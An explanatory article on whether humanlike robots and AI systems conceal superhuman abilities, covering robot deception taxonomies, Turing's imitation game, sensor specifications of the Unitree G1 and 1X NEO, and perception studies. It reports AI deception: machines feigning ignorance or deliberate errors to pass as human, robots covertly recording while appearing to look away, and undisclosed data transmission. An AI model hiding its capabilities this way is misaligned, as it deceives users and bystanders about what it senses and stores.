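# Should Humanlike Robots and AI Assistants Conceal Superhuman Capabilities?

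## What does it mean for a humanlike interface to conceal a capability?

A humanlike interface is the face, body, voice, persona or conversational manner that makes an AI system resemble a person. Home robots, voice assistants and on-screen avatars usually have one. Some of these systems also have superhuman capabilities, meaning they can sense, infer, remember or process more than a person in the same position could, even if they are bad at climbing stairs or taking a hint. Writers on robot ethics, privacy law and human-computer interaction have asked what follows when the resemblance leads people to misjudge the machine.

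Several papers use an example from *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017), an essay on privacy and home robots. In John Danaher's retelling in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), a social robot's eyes appear to look away from someone while a hidden video camera keeps recording. A person who is getting dressed and sees the eyes turn will probably take the movement for tact and carry on as if nobody were watching.

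The example contains a cue, a belief and a capability. The cue is the robot turning its eyes away, the belief is the person's conclusion that it cannot see them, and the capability is the other camera. Any one of these can occur without the others. The engineer who installed the camera sees the same cue but forms no false belief. A guest may assume that a plain plastic cylinder on a shelf cannot hear, even though it has no face or voice to encourage the mistake. So a humanlike cue alongside a hidden capability does not by itself prove that the cue misled anyone.

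The robot also hides two facts, that it has a second camera and that the camera is running. An owner who has read the manual may know about the camera but not know when it is on. A bystander, meaning someone the system senses but who neither bought it nor agreed to its terms, may not know either fact.

People can also credit a robot with an ability it lacks. Eyes painted on a robot with no camera may leave someone feeling watched. This is the opposite of the error made by the person getting dressed, who misses an ability the robot has. A robot with ornamental eyes and a working camera in its chest can cause both errors at once.

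### What an interface can hide

Sensing range is the most familiar example. The position of a person's eyes shows roughly what that person can see, but a manufacturer can put a robot's cameras anywhere on its body and add sensors that detect more than visible light. Danaher mentions infrared vision. Grossman (2018), in *Block that metaphor*, a column on the essay by Kaminski and colleagues and the work that followed it, mentions thermal sensors that can see through walls. In *Privacy at Home*, a study of robots and sensors in elderly people's homes, Schulz, Herstad and Holone (2018) chose a robot that sees through walls as one of three dilemmas to work through. Movement extends a robot's reach further. A phone or smart speaker can film or listen, as Grossman points out, but it stays where its owner put it.

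Inference is harder to notice because the sensor may be in plain sight while the conclusions that software draws from its recordings stay hidden. Grossman gives the example of a robot that identifies the tiny facial and bodily reactions that people cannot control and normally assume nobody has noticed. Someone may know that a robot has a camera without knowing that it can do this.

A humanlike interface can also conceal how much a system remembers. A friend who overhears a quarrel will forget most of the words, while a system can store all of them and search them years later. A designer can hide the system's speed simply by adding a pause. The interface can hide links to other systems too, since the household sees one machine in the kitchen, but its recordings may pass to the manufacturer or to other devices. Grossman describes a household robot as a projection of its manufacturer into personal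 space, but a small body with a friendly face doesn't give that impression.

Some robots let a person elsewhere steer them and look through their cameras. This case differs from the others because the operator has ordinary human eyesight. But the household makes a similar mistake, because people who think they are alone with a machine will do things in front of it that they would not do in front of a stranger. A statement that the device is a robot would be true, but it would not tell them that a person may be watching.

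### Silence, form and false signals

Suppose a robot has a rear-facing camera. Its maker could hide the camera by not mentioning it. If the robot is a featureless box, its appearance doesn't suggest whether it can see behind itself.

If the robot has a face with two large eyes at the front, people may conclude that it can't see them when they stand behind it. The maker still has not made any statement about the rear camera, but the robot's form suggests a human limit that the machine does not have. A social role can also suggest such a limit. Visitors don't expect a housekeeper to film them in the living room, so they may not expect a robot in that role to do so.

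A robot can go further by giving an active false signal. Its eyes turn away when a tactful person would look elsewhere, or it says that it isn't looking, while its rear camera keeps running. Somebody had to program the movement or the remark, so it is easier to ask what it was for. A face usually has an innocent explanation, since designers may choose big eyes because buyers like them.

These cases overlap, and the literature does not always categorize them in the same way. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) adopts a division of deception into "hiding the truth and showing the false". It classes a robot's human face as showing the false, and a chatbot's use of "I think" as hiding the truth, because the phrase covers up statistical calculation. The robot's averted eyes belong in both categories, because they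 falsely suggest that it has stopped paying attention and hide the fact that it is recording.

### Danaher's types of robotic deception

According to Danaher, a robot deceives when it uses a signal (speech, behaviour or physical appearance) in a way that breaks people's normal expectations of that signal and serves an ulterior end, whether its own or that of a third party such as its manufacturer. Most philosophical definitions of deception depend on the deceiver's intentions and beliefs. Danaher avoids such definitions because robots are accused of misrepresenting, among other things, whether they have intentions and beliefs. Plain silence probably falls outside Danaher's definition, since a featureless box with a camera sends no signal for anyone to misread.

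Danaher then sorts deceptive signals by their subject. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot, as when a diagnostic robot misleads a patient about their health to tempt them into treatment they do not need. Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or internal state that it lacks. One example is a robot that appears to look at someone but cannot see. Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or internal state that the robot does have. Danaher's own example is the robot with the averted eyes.

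Earlier writers tended to treat superficial state deception and hidden state deception as the same thing. Kaminski and colleagues proposed "honest anthropomorphism" as one of their design principles for home robots. Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger then built a taxonomy of dishonest anthropomorphism, the use of humanlike cues that mislead people about what a machine is doing or can do. Danaher objects that this label covers both faking a capacity and concealing one. A robot that looks away while a hidden camera records may have eyes that can see, in which case it conceals one capacity without faking another. Danaher regards hidden state deception as a kind of betrayal and most superficial state deception as no deception at all. The distinction is useful even to someone who rejects both views, because correcting a false belief that a robot can see requires telling people about an ability it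 lacks, while correcting a false belief that it has looked away requires telling them about one it has.

Ordinary people seem to draw a similar line. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) reports a study in which 498 people each judged one of three short stories, summarised here from the psychology news site PsyPost. A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband will be home soon (external state). A robot moving furniture in a shop complains of pain that it does not feel (superficial state). A housekeeping robot films a visitor without the visitor's knowledge (hidden state). Participants rated the filming as the most deceptive and approved of it least. However, each type of deception had only one story, and each story had its own setting. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from the situations, such as comforting a patient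 or filming a guest, rather than the type of deception.

### Identity disclosure and capability disclosure

The person getting dressed in the averted-eyes example already knows that the robot is not human, so identity disclosure (telling people that they are dealing with an AI and not a person) would change little. They lack capability disclosure, which would tell them what the robot can sense, infer, store and pass on.

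People can't tell from the word "robot" or "AI" what a machine can see or remember, because the machines called by those names differ so much. Some have no camera and some have six, and some store a conversation after it ends while others delete it. Someone who knows only the category has to guess the rest, and can easily base those guesses on the humanlike interface. Calo (2010), in *People Can Be So Fake*, drew on research in communications and psychology suggesting that people react to technology that imitates people as though a person were present, even when they know better. Babel and colleagues cite a related argument by the philosopher Marchegiani that users who know they are talking to a chatbot can still hold false beliefs about it and apply the wrong social norms. If that is right, a person can know that a robot is a machine and still assume it isn't paying attention to them when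 its eyes are turned away.

The framework that Babel and colleagues propose shows that a system can disclose that it is a machine without disclosing what it can do. Its four levels depend on what a system claims for itself. At Level 0 the system claims nothing human. At Level 1 it has humanlike features but reminds users that it is a machine, for example by saying "I am just a robot". At Level 2 it also presents itself as an agent with aims of its own, and at Level 3 it claims a self, with emotions and desires. Babel and colleagues recommend Level 1 as the standard for most applications. Yet a robot could meet every requirement of Level 1, including the reminder, while its second camera recorded the room, because none of the levels depends on what the machine can sense. The word "just" in the reminder might even mislead users by implying that the robot can do less than a person.

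Schafer and Edwards (2017) identified a version of this problem in *I Spy, with my Little Sensor*. They treated misleading vulnerable users about a robot's nature as a serious wrong, but distinguished it from other ways a design can mislead. They proposed amending an existing principle of robot ethics to require "transparency by design".

People can also know about a capability without knowing that they are talking to a machine. For example, a company can tell callers that it records their calls and analyses their voices, but leave them unaware that the voice answering them is synthetic.

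### Turing's deliberate mistakes

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which introduced the best-known test of machine intelligence, already considered a machine that hides its strength. In the test, which Turing called the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. One objection was that the interrogator could set some arithmetic and identify the machine by its "deadly accuracy". Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would not try to get the sums right, but would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". The mistakes had to be humanlike, and Turing thought a mechanical fault would probably reveal itself through a badly chosen mistake.

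An earlier passage may contain an example of the tactic. In a sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the respondent waits about 30 seconds before answering 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing does not mention the error or say whether the respondent is the machine, so the error could be an illustration of the tactic, a joke or a slip.

In Danaher's terms, a wrong sum given for this purpose is a false statement about something outside the machine and also conceals a capacity inside it, while the pause conceals the machine's speed.

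*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a modern version of Turing's imitation game. In five-minute text conversations involving 284 participants, an interrogator talked to a human and an AI system at the same time. The software delayed the AI's replies according to the length of the messages, and one set of instructions told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed for the human in 73% of its games with that persona and 36% without it. Turing had predicted that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, interrogators were right 27% of the time.

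Interrogators who cited a witness's lack of knowledge as the reason for their verdict were among the most accurate. One, for instance, chose the witness who "didn't know something that any AI should know". Jones and Bergen conclude that a model in this test "must appear to feign ignorance" on topics that most people know little about. It is unclear how much the feigning helped, because the persona also changed tone and vocabulary, and every AI system in the study had the delay.

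In both versions of the game, the machine hides an ability in order to hide that it is a machine. The home robot has no reason to do this, because everyone can see that it is a robot. The players also know that one of the two witnesses is a machine trying to fool them, while the person getting dressed does not know that the robot is doing so. Turing's remark is therefore a precedent for the technique, but a weak defence of using it on people who have not agreed to take part.

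### Four possible answers

The maker of the robot with the averted eyes could leave it as it is and conceal the camera. People might find the robot easier to live with, and the maker might have a reason for secrecy that outweighs the deception. The maker could instead disclose the capability with a spoken explanation, a notice at the front door for visitors, or a light that comes on whenever any camera is recording. But the averted eyes would still suggest that the robot isn't watching, which could make the disclosure less effective.

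Designers could remove the misleading cue by leaving out the robot's eyes, or by placing them where its cameras are so that its gaze matches its field of view. The cameras would still record, but the robot would no longer appear to look away while they did.

The last option is to limit the capability to match the cue, so that every camera switches off when the robot's eyes turn away. Kaminski and colleagues wrote of technology that could help home robots "keep their promises, avert their eyes", and on this reading the robot would actually stop looking. But it then couldn't notice that someone had fallen. Schulz and colleagues also discussed the dilemma of turning sensors on and off for elderly people living at home.

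A maker can combine these answers, for instance by switching off the bedroom camera and announcing the one in the hall. Disclosure and a change of form can correct expectations that are too high or too low, but limiting a capability helps only when the machine can do more than it appears to. For a robot with painted eyes and no camera, the equivalent step would be to add a camera.

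## What can robots sense, and do people know it?

The robot with the averted eyes is a thought experiment, but the robots that people could order in 2026 have specific sensors, which their makers list publicly. Two humanoids show how much these sensors vary: the G1, from the Chinese company Unitree, and NEO, a household robot from the Californian company 1X.

### The Unitree G1

The G1 stands 132 centimetres tall, weighs about 35 kilograms and starts at $13,500 before tax and shipping. Unitree lists a depth camera, a 3D LiDAR and an array of four microphones. A depth camera records what things look like and how far away they are. LiDAR sends out laser light and measures the reflections to map the shapes around the robot as a cloud of points.

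The LiDAR goes furthest beyond human senses. Unitree's *G1 Brochure* (2025) advertises "360° detection" and lists the sensor as Livox's Mid-360. According to Livox's *Mid-360* product page, the sensor covers a full circle horizontally and 59° vertically, detects objects as close as 10 centimetres and works in bright light or darkness. It can therefore detect someone standing behind a G1 in an unlit room, where a person in the robot's place would see nothing. The sensor is also easy to miss. Livox tells robot makers that they can embed most of it "hidden out of sight", leaving a window of 4.5 by 2.5 centimetres.

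In other ways LiDAR is worse than eyesight. It can detect a person in a doorway but cannot read a letter in their hand, and a wall or thick curtain blocks it. The G1 relies on its camera for detail. Unitree's specifications don't give that camera's field of view, but *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2025) puts the human field of view at over 180° and a typical robot camera's at under 60°. So a G1 may detect a shape behind it but have no camera image of something a person would see in their peripheral vision.

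The G1's microphones are harder to compare with human hearing. Software can compare sound from several microphones to locate its source or suppress noise, but people can locate sounds and follow one voice in a crowd with two ears. Unitree does not publish how faint or distant a sound the G1 can detect, and the number of microphones alone is not enough to conclude that it hears better than a person.

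In *Cybersecurity AI*, independent researchers Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) examined the G1's hardware, software and network traffic. They counted two microphones where Unitree's specifications list four, and found a satellite-positioning receiver that the specifications omit. They also reported that the robot's voice software captures sound continuously without giving people nearby any sign of it.

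The robot contacted outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. In a ten-minute recording of this traffic, each message held about 4.5 kilobytes of data about the robot rather than the room: battery readings, orientation, joint torque and temperature, memory use, and a list of which functions were switched on. The researchers also found software for streaming video to the cloud, but wrote that their limited inspection could not confirm that the robot was sending audio or video. The abstract of a longer report, Mayoral-Vilches's *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), does list audio and visual data among what the G1 transmits. The recorded messages fit the first, more cautious account better.

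The researchers reported traffic of about one megabit per second on the main connection. That is thousands of times more than a 4.5-kilobyte message every five minutes would need, and they do not explain the rest. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops the security tool that the paper promotes, which is a reason to separate what the team recorded from what it suspected.

### 1X's NEO

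NEO is closer to human size, at 5 feet 6 inches and 66 pounds, and wears a soft knitted suit. 1X's *NEO Home Robot* page lists two fisheye cameras, four microphones, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G, but no LiDAR. Fisheye lenses take in a very wide angle, though 1X does not publish the figure. The cameras work as a stereo pair, with overlapping views like those of two eyes, so NEO's field of view may be close to a person's. Nothing in the specifications suggests that it can see behind itself without turning round, so a guest who assumes that it sees roughly what a person would see may be about right.

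NEO's microphones use beamforming, which combines signals to favour sound from one direction. In the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) wrote that NEO can recognise when someone is addressing it, so that it "listens and responds only when appropriate". To tell which remarks are meant for the robot, however, its software must also process remarks that might not be. They did not state whether NEO keeps any of that speech. They promised that NEO will recognise ingredients on a kitchen counter and recall earlier conversations. A housekeeper could do both, and 1X does not specify how much NEO remembers or for how long.

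The biggest difference between NEO and a housekeeper is that someone elsewhere can see and hear through it. When NEO does not know how to do a chore, its owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee guides it remotely, using its cameras and microphones (BGR, *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*). *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reports that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. 1X's current product page describes NEO as autonomous "by default", with employees stepping in for unfamiliar chores.

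A guest who watches NEO unload the dishwasher during one of these sessions might credit the robot with the employee's skill, and might not realise that the employee can see them.

1X has some safeguards against the second mistake. According to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025), an operator needs the owner's approval to take control, the owner can put rooms off limits, and the company can blur people in the operator's view. Lighted rings at NEO's ears change colour while an operator is active. But the rings also show NEO's battery level and attention, so a visitor would have to know the colour code. The owner can also approve an operator without the visitor knowing. The operator may even be the owner, because 1X advertises that customers can pilot NEO "from anywhere in the world" with a phone app and a headset. A babysitter alone in the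 house with NEO may have more reason to think about the owner operating it than about 1X's staff doing so.

NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month on subscription. 1X planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. Evidence about how people live with NEO over months will take longer.

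### Why a moving robot has to track people

Unlike a smart speaker, a robot that walks through a kitchen needs to know where people are to do its job. It has to continually detect the people around it, estimate each person's speed and direction, predict where they will be a moment later, and choose a path that keeps clear of them. If it stopped registering people whenever it turned its eyes away, it could walk into them. A maker who wants to limit the robot's sensing to match its gaze would therefore have to stop the robot moving or leave at least one sensor on.

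Some researchers want robots to track people's attention as well as their positions. *In View or Out of View?* (2026) describes earlier systems that record which way a person is heading, or model their field of view as a cone to work out what they can see. Others estimate which parts of the surroundings a person has noticed. Such a robot needs to detect whether someone has seen it coming, because a person facing away won't see a warning gesture.

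However, a robot can navigate without collecting everything its sensors make available. To avoid a collision, it needs a person's position and speed for a few seconds, but not the person's identity or a recording. Amazon's wheeled home robot, Astro, also needs a lasting map of the house. Amazon sends mapping information from Astro's navigation sensors to its cloud, but states that the map data contains no images or video. A robot may need to detect a visitor in the hall to move safely, but that need alone doesn't justify storing pictures of the visit.

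### The perceptual belief problem

Suppose a G1 is walking down a corridor towards someone crouching to tie a shoelace. To decide whether to move out of its way, that person has to judge whether the robot has detected them. Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke of Linköping University in Sweden call this the perceptual belief problem, the difficulty of judging what a robot knows or believes about its surroundings through perception.

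People can easily judge what someone else can see, because they know from experience what eyes can do. A robot's eyes are a much poorer guide to what it can sense. Even someone who knows exactly where the sensors are may misjudge what the robot recognizes, because software has to interpret the readings before the robot can act on them. For example, a G1 humanoid robot's LiDAR could return a cluster of points from a crouching person, and its software could classify them as a box.

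Thellman and Ziemke argue in *The Perceptual Belief Problem* that this makes a robot's behavior hard to explain. If a robot stops in the middle of a room, an onlooker who does not know what it has detected cannot tell whether it is broken or waiting for a child to pass. It also makes conversation harder, since "pass me that cup" only works if both parties know about the same cup. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) calls the difficulty a known problem in social robotics, and defines it more broadly as a mismatch between a robot's actual perceptual and cognitive capacities and those people think it has. This definition covers people who expect too much of a robot as well as those who expect too little.

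### The Snackbot interviews

Lee and co-authors (2011) did an early study of whether people know what a working robot can sense. They interviewed ten people about the Snackbot, a snack delivery robot. Few could identify its sensors, and its 360-degree camera surprised them most.

The camera surprised people, so they had evidently underestimated a superhuman capability of a real robot, as in the averted-eyes example. Their failure to name the other sensors is weaker evidence of underestimation, because someone who has never heard of a laser rangefinder may still correctly assume that a robot moving down a corridor can tell where they are.

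The study was exploratory. Ten interviews can reveal a misunderstanding that researchers had not thought to look for, but they cannot show how common it is in the wider population. The study also did not isolate the cause of the surprise, so people might have been equally surprised to find an all-round camera on an ordinary object such as a filing cabinet.

### Thellman and Ziemke's experiments

Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, tested people's assumptions under more controlled conditions, with 155 participants in four experiments. They used an eye tracker rather than asking participants what a robot could see. Psychologists have also used their method, an anticipatory-looking false-belief task, with two-year-olds.

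Each participant watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, facing two baskets. An experimenter put a ball in the basket on the viewer's left, asked the robot where the ball was, and the robot pointed. Once participants were familiar with this routine, someone drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the basket on the right. The experimenter then asked again. Viewers who thought the robot had seen the move would expect it to raise the arm on the right, while those who thought it had missed the move would expect the arm on the left. People tend to look towards a movement they expect, so a glance at one arm before either moved counted as a prediction. In a practice round without the curtain, 20 of the 22 glances went to the correct arm, which suggests that participants thought the robot could see the ball and answer sensibly.

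In the first experiment, 30 participants saw a blackout curtain and another 30 saw a transparent shower curtain. With the blackout curtain, 11 of 13 glances went to the left arm, so most of these viewers assumed that the robot could not see through a curtain that would block a person's view. With the transparent curtain, 4 of 10 glances went to the left and 6 to the right, which is close to what chance would produce. These viewers may have been unsure whether the robot could see through even a curtain that a person could see through.

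The second experiment, on hearing, used the same blackout curtain with another 30 participants, but the containers now made distinctive noises when the experimenter opened them and dropped the ball in. A person behind the curtain could have worked out from the sounds where the ball had gone. All eight recorded glances went to the same arm, and Thellman and Ziemke conclude that participants assumed the robot could hear the move and understand what it meant.

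The paper reports the hearing result inconsistently. The results section gives the arm as the left, which under the experiment's coding would mean that participants thought the robot had *not* heard, but the discussion treats the result throughout as showing that they thought it had. This is most likely a misprint, but the hearing result deserves less weight than the vision result until someone checks it against the data, which Thellman and Ziemke have made public.

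#### Learning by watching

In the third experiment, the participants from the two vision conditions watched the robot do the task five times. The robot behind the blackout curtain always pointed to the ball's true location, as if it could see through the cloth, while the robot behind the transparent curtain always pointed to the wrong one. The table shows how often participants' glances predicted what the robot would do.

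| Trial | Predictions recorded | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 26% |
| 2 | 22 | 64% |
| 3 | 26 | 73% |
| 4 | 20 | 75% |
| 5 | 26 | 69% |

The upward trend was statistically significant (p = 0.003), and most of the improvement came after a single observation. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people can gradually "tune in" to a robot's unfamiliar senses by watching it. Viewers could also have learned a rule, such as "this robot always points to the ball" or "this robot always points to the empty basket", without forming any view about what the robot could see. Such a rule would be enough to predict where the robot would point in the next video, but it might not help a viewer predict whether the robot could see them through a bedroom curtain.

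#### Telling people in advance

The fourth experiment used new participants. Before each trial, 32 of them read a statement about the robot's abilities, while 33 read nothing. Before the blackout-curtain trial, the first group read that the robot could see through things that people cannot. Before the transparent-curtain trial, they read that it could not see through some things that people can. Before the noisy trial, they read that it could neither locate objects by sound nor see through opaque structures.

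Across the three trials, participants who had read the statements made 24 correct predictions out of 38 (63%), compared with 16 out of 36 (44%) for the others. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.106), and Thellman and Ziemke conclude that verbal information might have limited value. They suggest that the assumption that a robot perceives as people do may be strong enough to resist correction.

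The overall result of "no significant effect" is too pessimistic for the question of hidden capabilities, because telling people about the robot's superhuman ability appeared to help. In the blackout-curtain trial, the only one in which the robot had such an ability, the statement raised the share of correct predictions by 42 percentage points (p = 0.020). The trials that showed no significant benefit were about abilities the robot lacked. This is still weak support for disclosure, because it is one of three comparisons and rests on a small number of glances. The blackout-curtain trial also always came first, before participants had to replace one description of the robot with another.

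#### How far the results go

The main weakness throughout is missing data. On average, only 38% of participants in a trial glanced at either arm before it moved, so a sample of 30 often shrank to about a dozen. Thellman and Ziemke calculated that this smaller sample was enough to detect the large effects they found with the blackout curtain. They acknowledge that they could have missed a small or medium effect of the transparent curtain.

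The participants were mostly in their twenties, and they watched videos of only one robot model, Pepper. Thellman and Ziemke argue that the findings probably apply more widely, because earlier research found that people reason about beliefs in much the same way whether they watch a doll, a cartoon character or a real person. But they write that "we do not know" whether the results hold for all robots, all people and live encounters. They also did not compare Pepper with a person or a machine of another shape, so the experiments cannot show that its humanlike form caused participants' assumptions.

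Pepper had no working vision in the videos. The participants who looked to the left arm would have been wrong only if the robot could see through cloth, which most real robots can't. Neither Unitree nor 1X lists a sensor that can see through a blackout curtain. The experiment found that people start by assuming a robot's sight stops where a person's would. This assumption leads them to underestimate robots that can see more. For a G1, the more relevant test would put the participant behind the robot or turn off the lights.

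### When people expect too much

The same assumption can make people overestimate a robot. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier study of theirs in which a person at the right-hand end of a table asked a robot tidying the middle to pass a cup from the left-hand end. The cup was outside the robot's field of view, and the robot had not had a chance to turn its head to look for it. Participants assumed that the robot could see the cup, as a person standing there could, and expected it to hand the cup over. Wang and colleagues later tested visual markers intended to correct that mistake.

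Pepper's camera covers 54.4°, while the G1's LiDAR covers a full 360°. Someone who assumes that both robots have a human field of view of 180° would overestimate Pepper's coverage by more than a factor of three and miss half of the G1's. A general warning that robots see more than people think would correct the mistake about the G1 but make the one about Pepper worse.

People are also likely to discover these mistakes at different rates. If someone asks a robot for a cup it can't see, it will fail to bring the cup, and the person will learn something about the limits of its vision. Thellman and Ziemke's participants learned in a similar way, because the robot pointed to a basket to show them what it had supposedly seen. But a G1 that detects someone behind it may only adjust its path by a few centimetres. If it never acts on what it detects, that person could share a room with it for months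 without finding out that it can sense them there.

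## Is the humanlike form to blame?

A guest who doesn't realise that a G1 can detect them from behind may be misled by its resemblance to a person, or may never have come across a laser sensor. Either could explain why people were surprised by the Snackbot's all-round camera. Lee and co-authors suggested that people might expect a humanlike robot to have humanlike senses, but they did not test this.

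To find out whether a humanlike form causes people to misjudge what a machine can do, researchers need to compare at least two machines that differ in form but not in capability. They could fit identical sensors to a robot with a face and to a plain box, show each to a randomly chosen half of the participants, and ask everyone what the machine can detect. If the face misleads people, those who saw the robot should make more mistakes than those who saw the box.

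Comparing robots already on sale doesn't solve the problem, because form and capability often change together. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu et al., 2026) notes that a robot can have a 360° field of view, but recommends that humanoids prioritize a forward-facing camera at about human eye height. This saves computing power and gives the robot a view similar to that of the people around it. If a maker follows this advice, the robot's face will be a fairly good guide to what its camera can see.

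### Two predictions

The claim that humanlike form misleads people can mean two things. The first is that a face or a human body makes people credit a machine with more mind and competence, such as the ability to plan, feel or do chores. The second, the human-limits prediction, is that a human form makes people assume the machine's senses are as limited as a person's.

The two claims describe opposite errors. People overestimate a machine when they credit it with extra mind and competence, but they underestimate one that can see behind itself when they assume it has human limits. Evidence that humanlike robots seem more intelligent therefore does not support the prediction that people assume such robots have human limits. To test that prediction, researchers have to ask people whether a robot has an ability humans lack, such as seeing in the dark.

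### Appearance and attributed mind

*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, by Hana Kopecka and Jose Such, comes close to the design described above. Kopecka and Such showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots, with 60 people per robot. The robots came from a database that scores human likeness out of 100. Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has a single gripper arm, scores about 10. Nao, a small humanoid, scores 46, and Nadine, which looks like a woman, scores 97. The rest of the survey was the same for everyone, and it described the robot as an autonomous helper for household chores.

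Participants read descriptions of ten robot actions, such as watering a plant, and wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give for each. Kopecka and Such sorted the 1,800 answers by whether the participant had attributed a mental capacity to the robot. "The robot wants to look after the user's health" counted, while an answer about programming or sensors did not. Participants attributed a mental capacity in 64% of explanations for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The correlation with human likeness was weak but statistically significant (ρ = 0.176, p = 0.018).

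The robot's appearance therefore made some difference, but most explanations attributed a mind to even the least humanlike robot. Kopecka and Such suggest that the description may have caused this, because a machine that does chores on its own must have some way of perceiving and planning. The robots also differed in more than human likeness. For example, participants called Nadine eerie far more often than the other two.

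Some of the answers are relevant to the human-limits prediction. If a human form makes people think in terms of human senses, explanations such as "it saw creases in the fabric" should become more common as robots look more human. They did not (ρ = 0.003), and neither did explanations involving perception in general. However, participants were more likely to write that the Toyota robot had scanned something or used a sensor. People may be more likely to imagine sensors, rather than human senses, in a robot that looks less like a person. These explanations don't show how much people think a robot can see, since one that "saw creases" could have cameras all round its head. The study was also exploratory, and Kopecka and Such did not correct for the many correlations they tested.

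To avoid comparing different robots, Broadbent and colleagues (2013), in *Robots with Display Screens*, changed only the face on one robot's screen. Participants rated the robot higher on agency (roughly, the capacity to think and act) and experience (the capacity to feel) when it had a humanlike face than when it had none. A less humanlike silver face also raised both ratings. The differences between the two faces were not statistically significant, so the experiment is stronger evidence for an effect of having a face than for an added effect of making the face more humanlike.

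Resemblance may also have to reach a certain level before it has an effect. Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016), in *Seeing Minds in Others*, found no change in how much mind people attributed to pictures ranging from a mechanical robot to a humanoid one. Ratings rose only once the pictures included human features. Kopecka and Such found high rates of mind attribution even for their most mechanical robot, and suggest the difference is due to method. Martini and colleagues asked people directly whether a robot had a mind, which may have made people more cautious than they would be when explaining what it did.

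*FFAB* (Haring, Watanabe and colleagues, 2018) calls the tendency to infer a robot's function from its shape the "form function attribution bias". In *Anthropomorphism of Robots* (Crowell, Deska and colleagues, 2019), participants rated a humanoid robot as more useful, expressive and durable than a non-humanoid one. Durability has little to do with having a mind, so a human shape seems to raise ratings of unrelated qualities too. But these ratings don't show what participants thought the robots could sense.

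### Robots with and without eyes

Eyes allow a more specific test, because they are the part of a face that suggests sight. Jari Hietanen and Samuli Linnunsalo of Tampere University and Dennis Küster of the University of Bremen published two experiments on eyes in *The impact of eyes on attributions of agency and experience in humanoid robots* (2026). They used an AI image generator to make 48 realistic pictures of humanoid robots, in matching versions with and without eyes.

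In the first experiment in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026), 200 people each saw 24 pictures of robots and answered four questions about each one on a nine-point scale, such as whether it could control itself or feel fear. They rated robots with eyes higher for both agency and experience, and the effect was larger for robots that looked like children. Robots with screens for faces scored slightly higher than those with physical faces. The researchers suspect that people associate screens with advanced computers, in which case looking like a machine can also raise expectations.

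In the second experiment, 100 new participants took an implicit association test, which required them to sort pictures and words as fast as they could. They were quicker to pair words such as "autonomous" or "emotional" with robots that had eyes, and words such as "mindless" or "unfeeling" with robots that did not. Hietanen concludes in Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot's mind* (2025) that eyes affect people's perception of a mind at a preconscious level.

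This goes a little further than the test supports. A quick association between eyes and "planful" doesn't mean that someone believes the robot can plan. The words for having a mind are also mostly more flattering than the words for lacking one, so participants may partly have been showing a preference for robots with eyes. The first experiment has neither problem, and it is good evidence that people attribute more mind to robots with eyes, at least in still pictures and among people from Western, English-speaking countries. But a high rating for self-control doesn't show whether the person thinks the robot can see behind itself.

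### A humanlike voice

A voice or a conversational manner can also make a machine seem human. In *Perceived Robot Capability*, Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015) kept a robot's appearance the same and varied its speech. In the videos, the robot fetched a microwave meal while an actor washed dishes nearby. It either stayed silent, gave warnings such as "Be careful, I'm going to move backwards", made small talk about basketball, or did both. In half the videos it dropped the meal. The analysis covered 186 people, who each watched two videos and rated the robot's ability to do 14 practical tasks, such as laundry and pet care.

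Speech raised the average rating for practical ability from 4.35 to 4.74 on a seven-point scale, even though talking doesn't help a robot do laundry. When the robot succeeded, it was rated higher if it had made small talk than if it had given warnings (5.59 against 5.18). When it dropped the meal, it was rated lower if it had made small talk (3.93 against 4.14). Some participants commented that the warnings had shown them the robot's limits. Small talk seems to have raised expectations that the robot then failed to meet.

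Cha and colleagues also found people giving a robot too little credit. Doubling its speed raised ratings of its practical ability only from 3.66 to 4.00, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that people may expect any reasonable robot to work at a human pace. However, the paper reports 14 remaining participants and a statistical test that would require 26, so this result deserves little weight. The robot was also still much slower than a person, so the result can't show how people judge a superhuman ability.

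### Taking a robot's point of view

The experiments that come closest to testing the human-limits prediction use the dot perspective task. Participants see a picture of a room with a figure standing in the middle, facing one wall. Up to three dots appear on the walls, and some may be behind the figure. Before each picture, participants read whose viewpoint to take and then a number. They have to decide quickly whether that many dots are visible from that viewpoint.

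Suppose there is one dot in front of the figure and one behind it. A participant asked how many dots they themselves see should answer two. If they are slower or make more errors than when both dots are in front of the figure, the figure's view has interfered with their own. Psychologists call this an altercentric intrusion, and many take it as a sign that people automatically work out what someone else can see, even when they don't need to.

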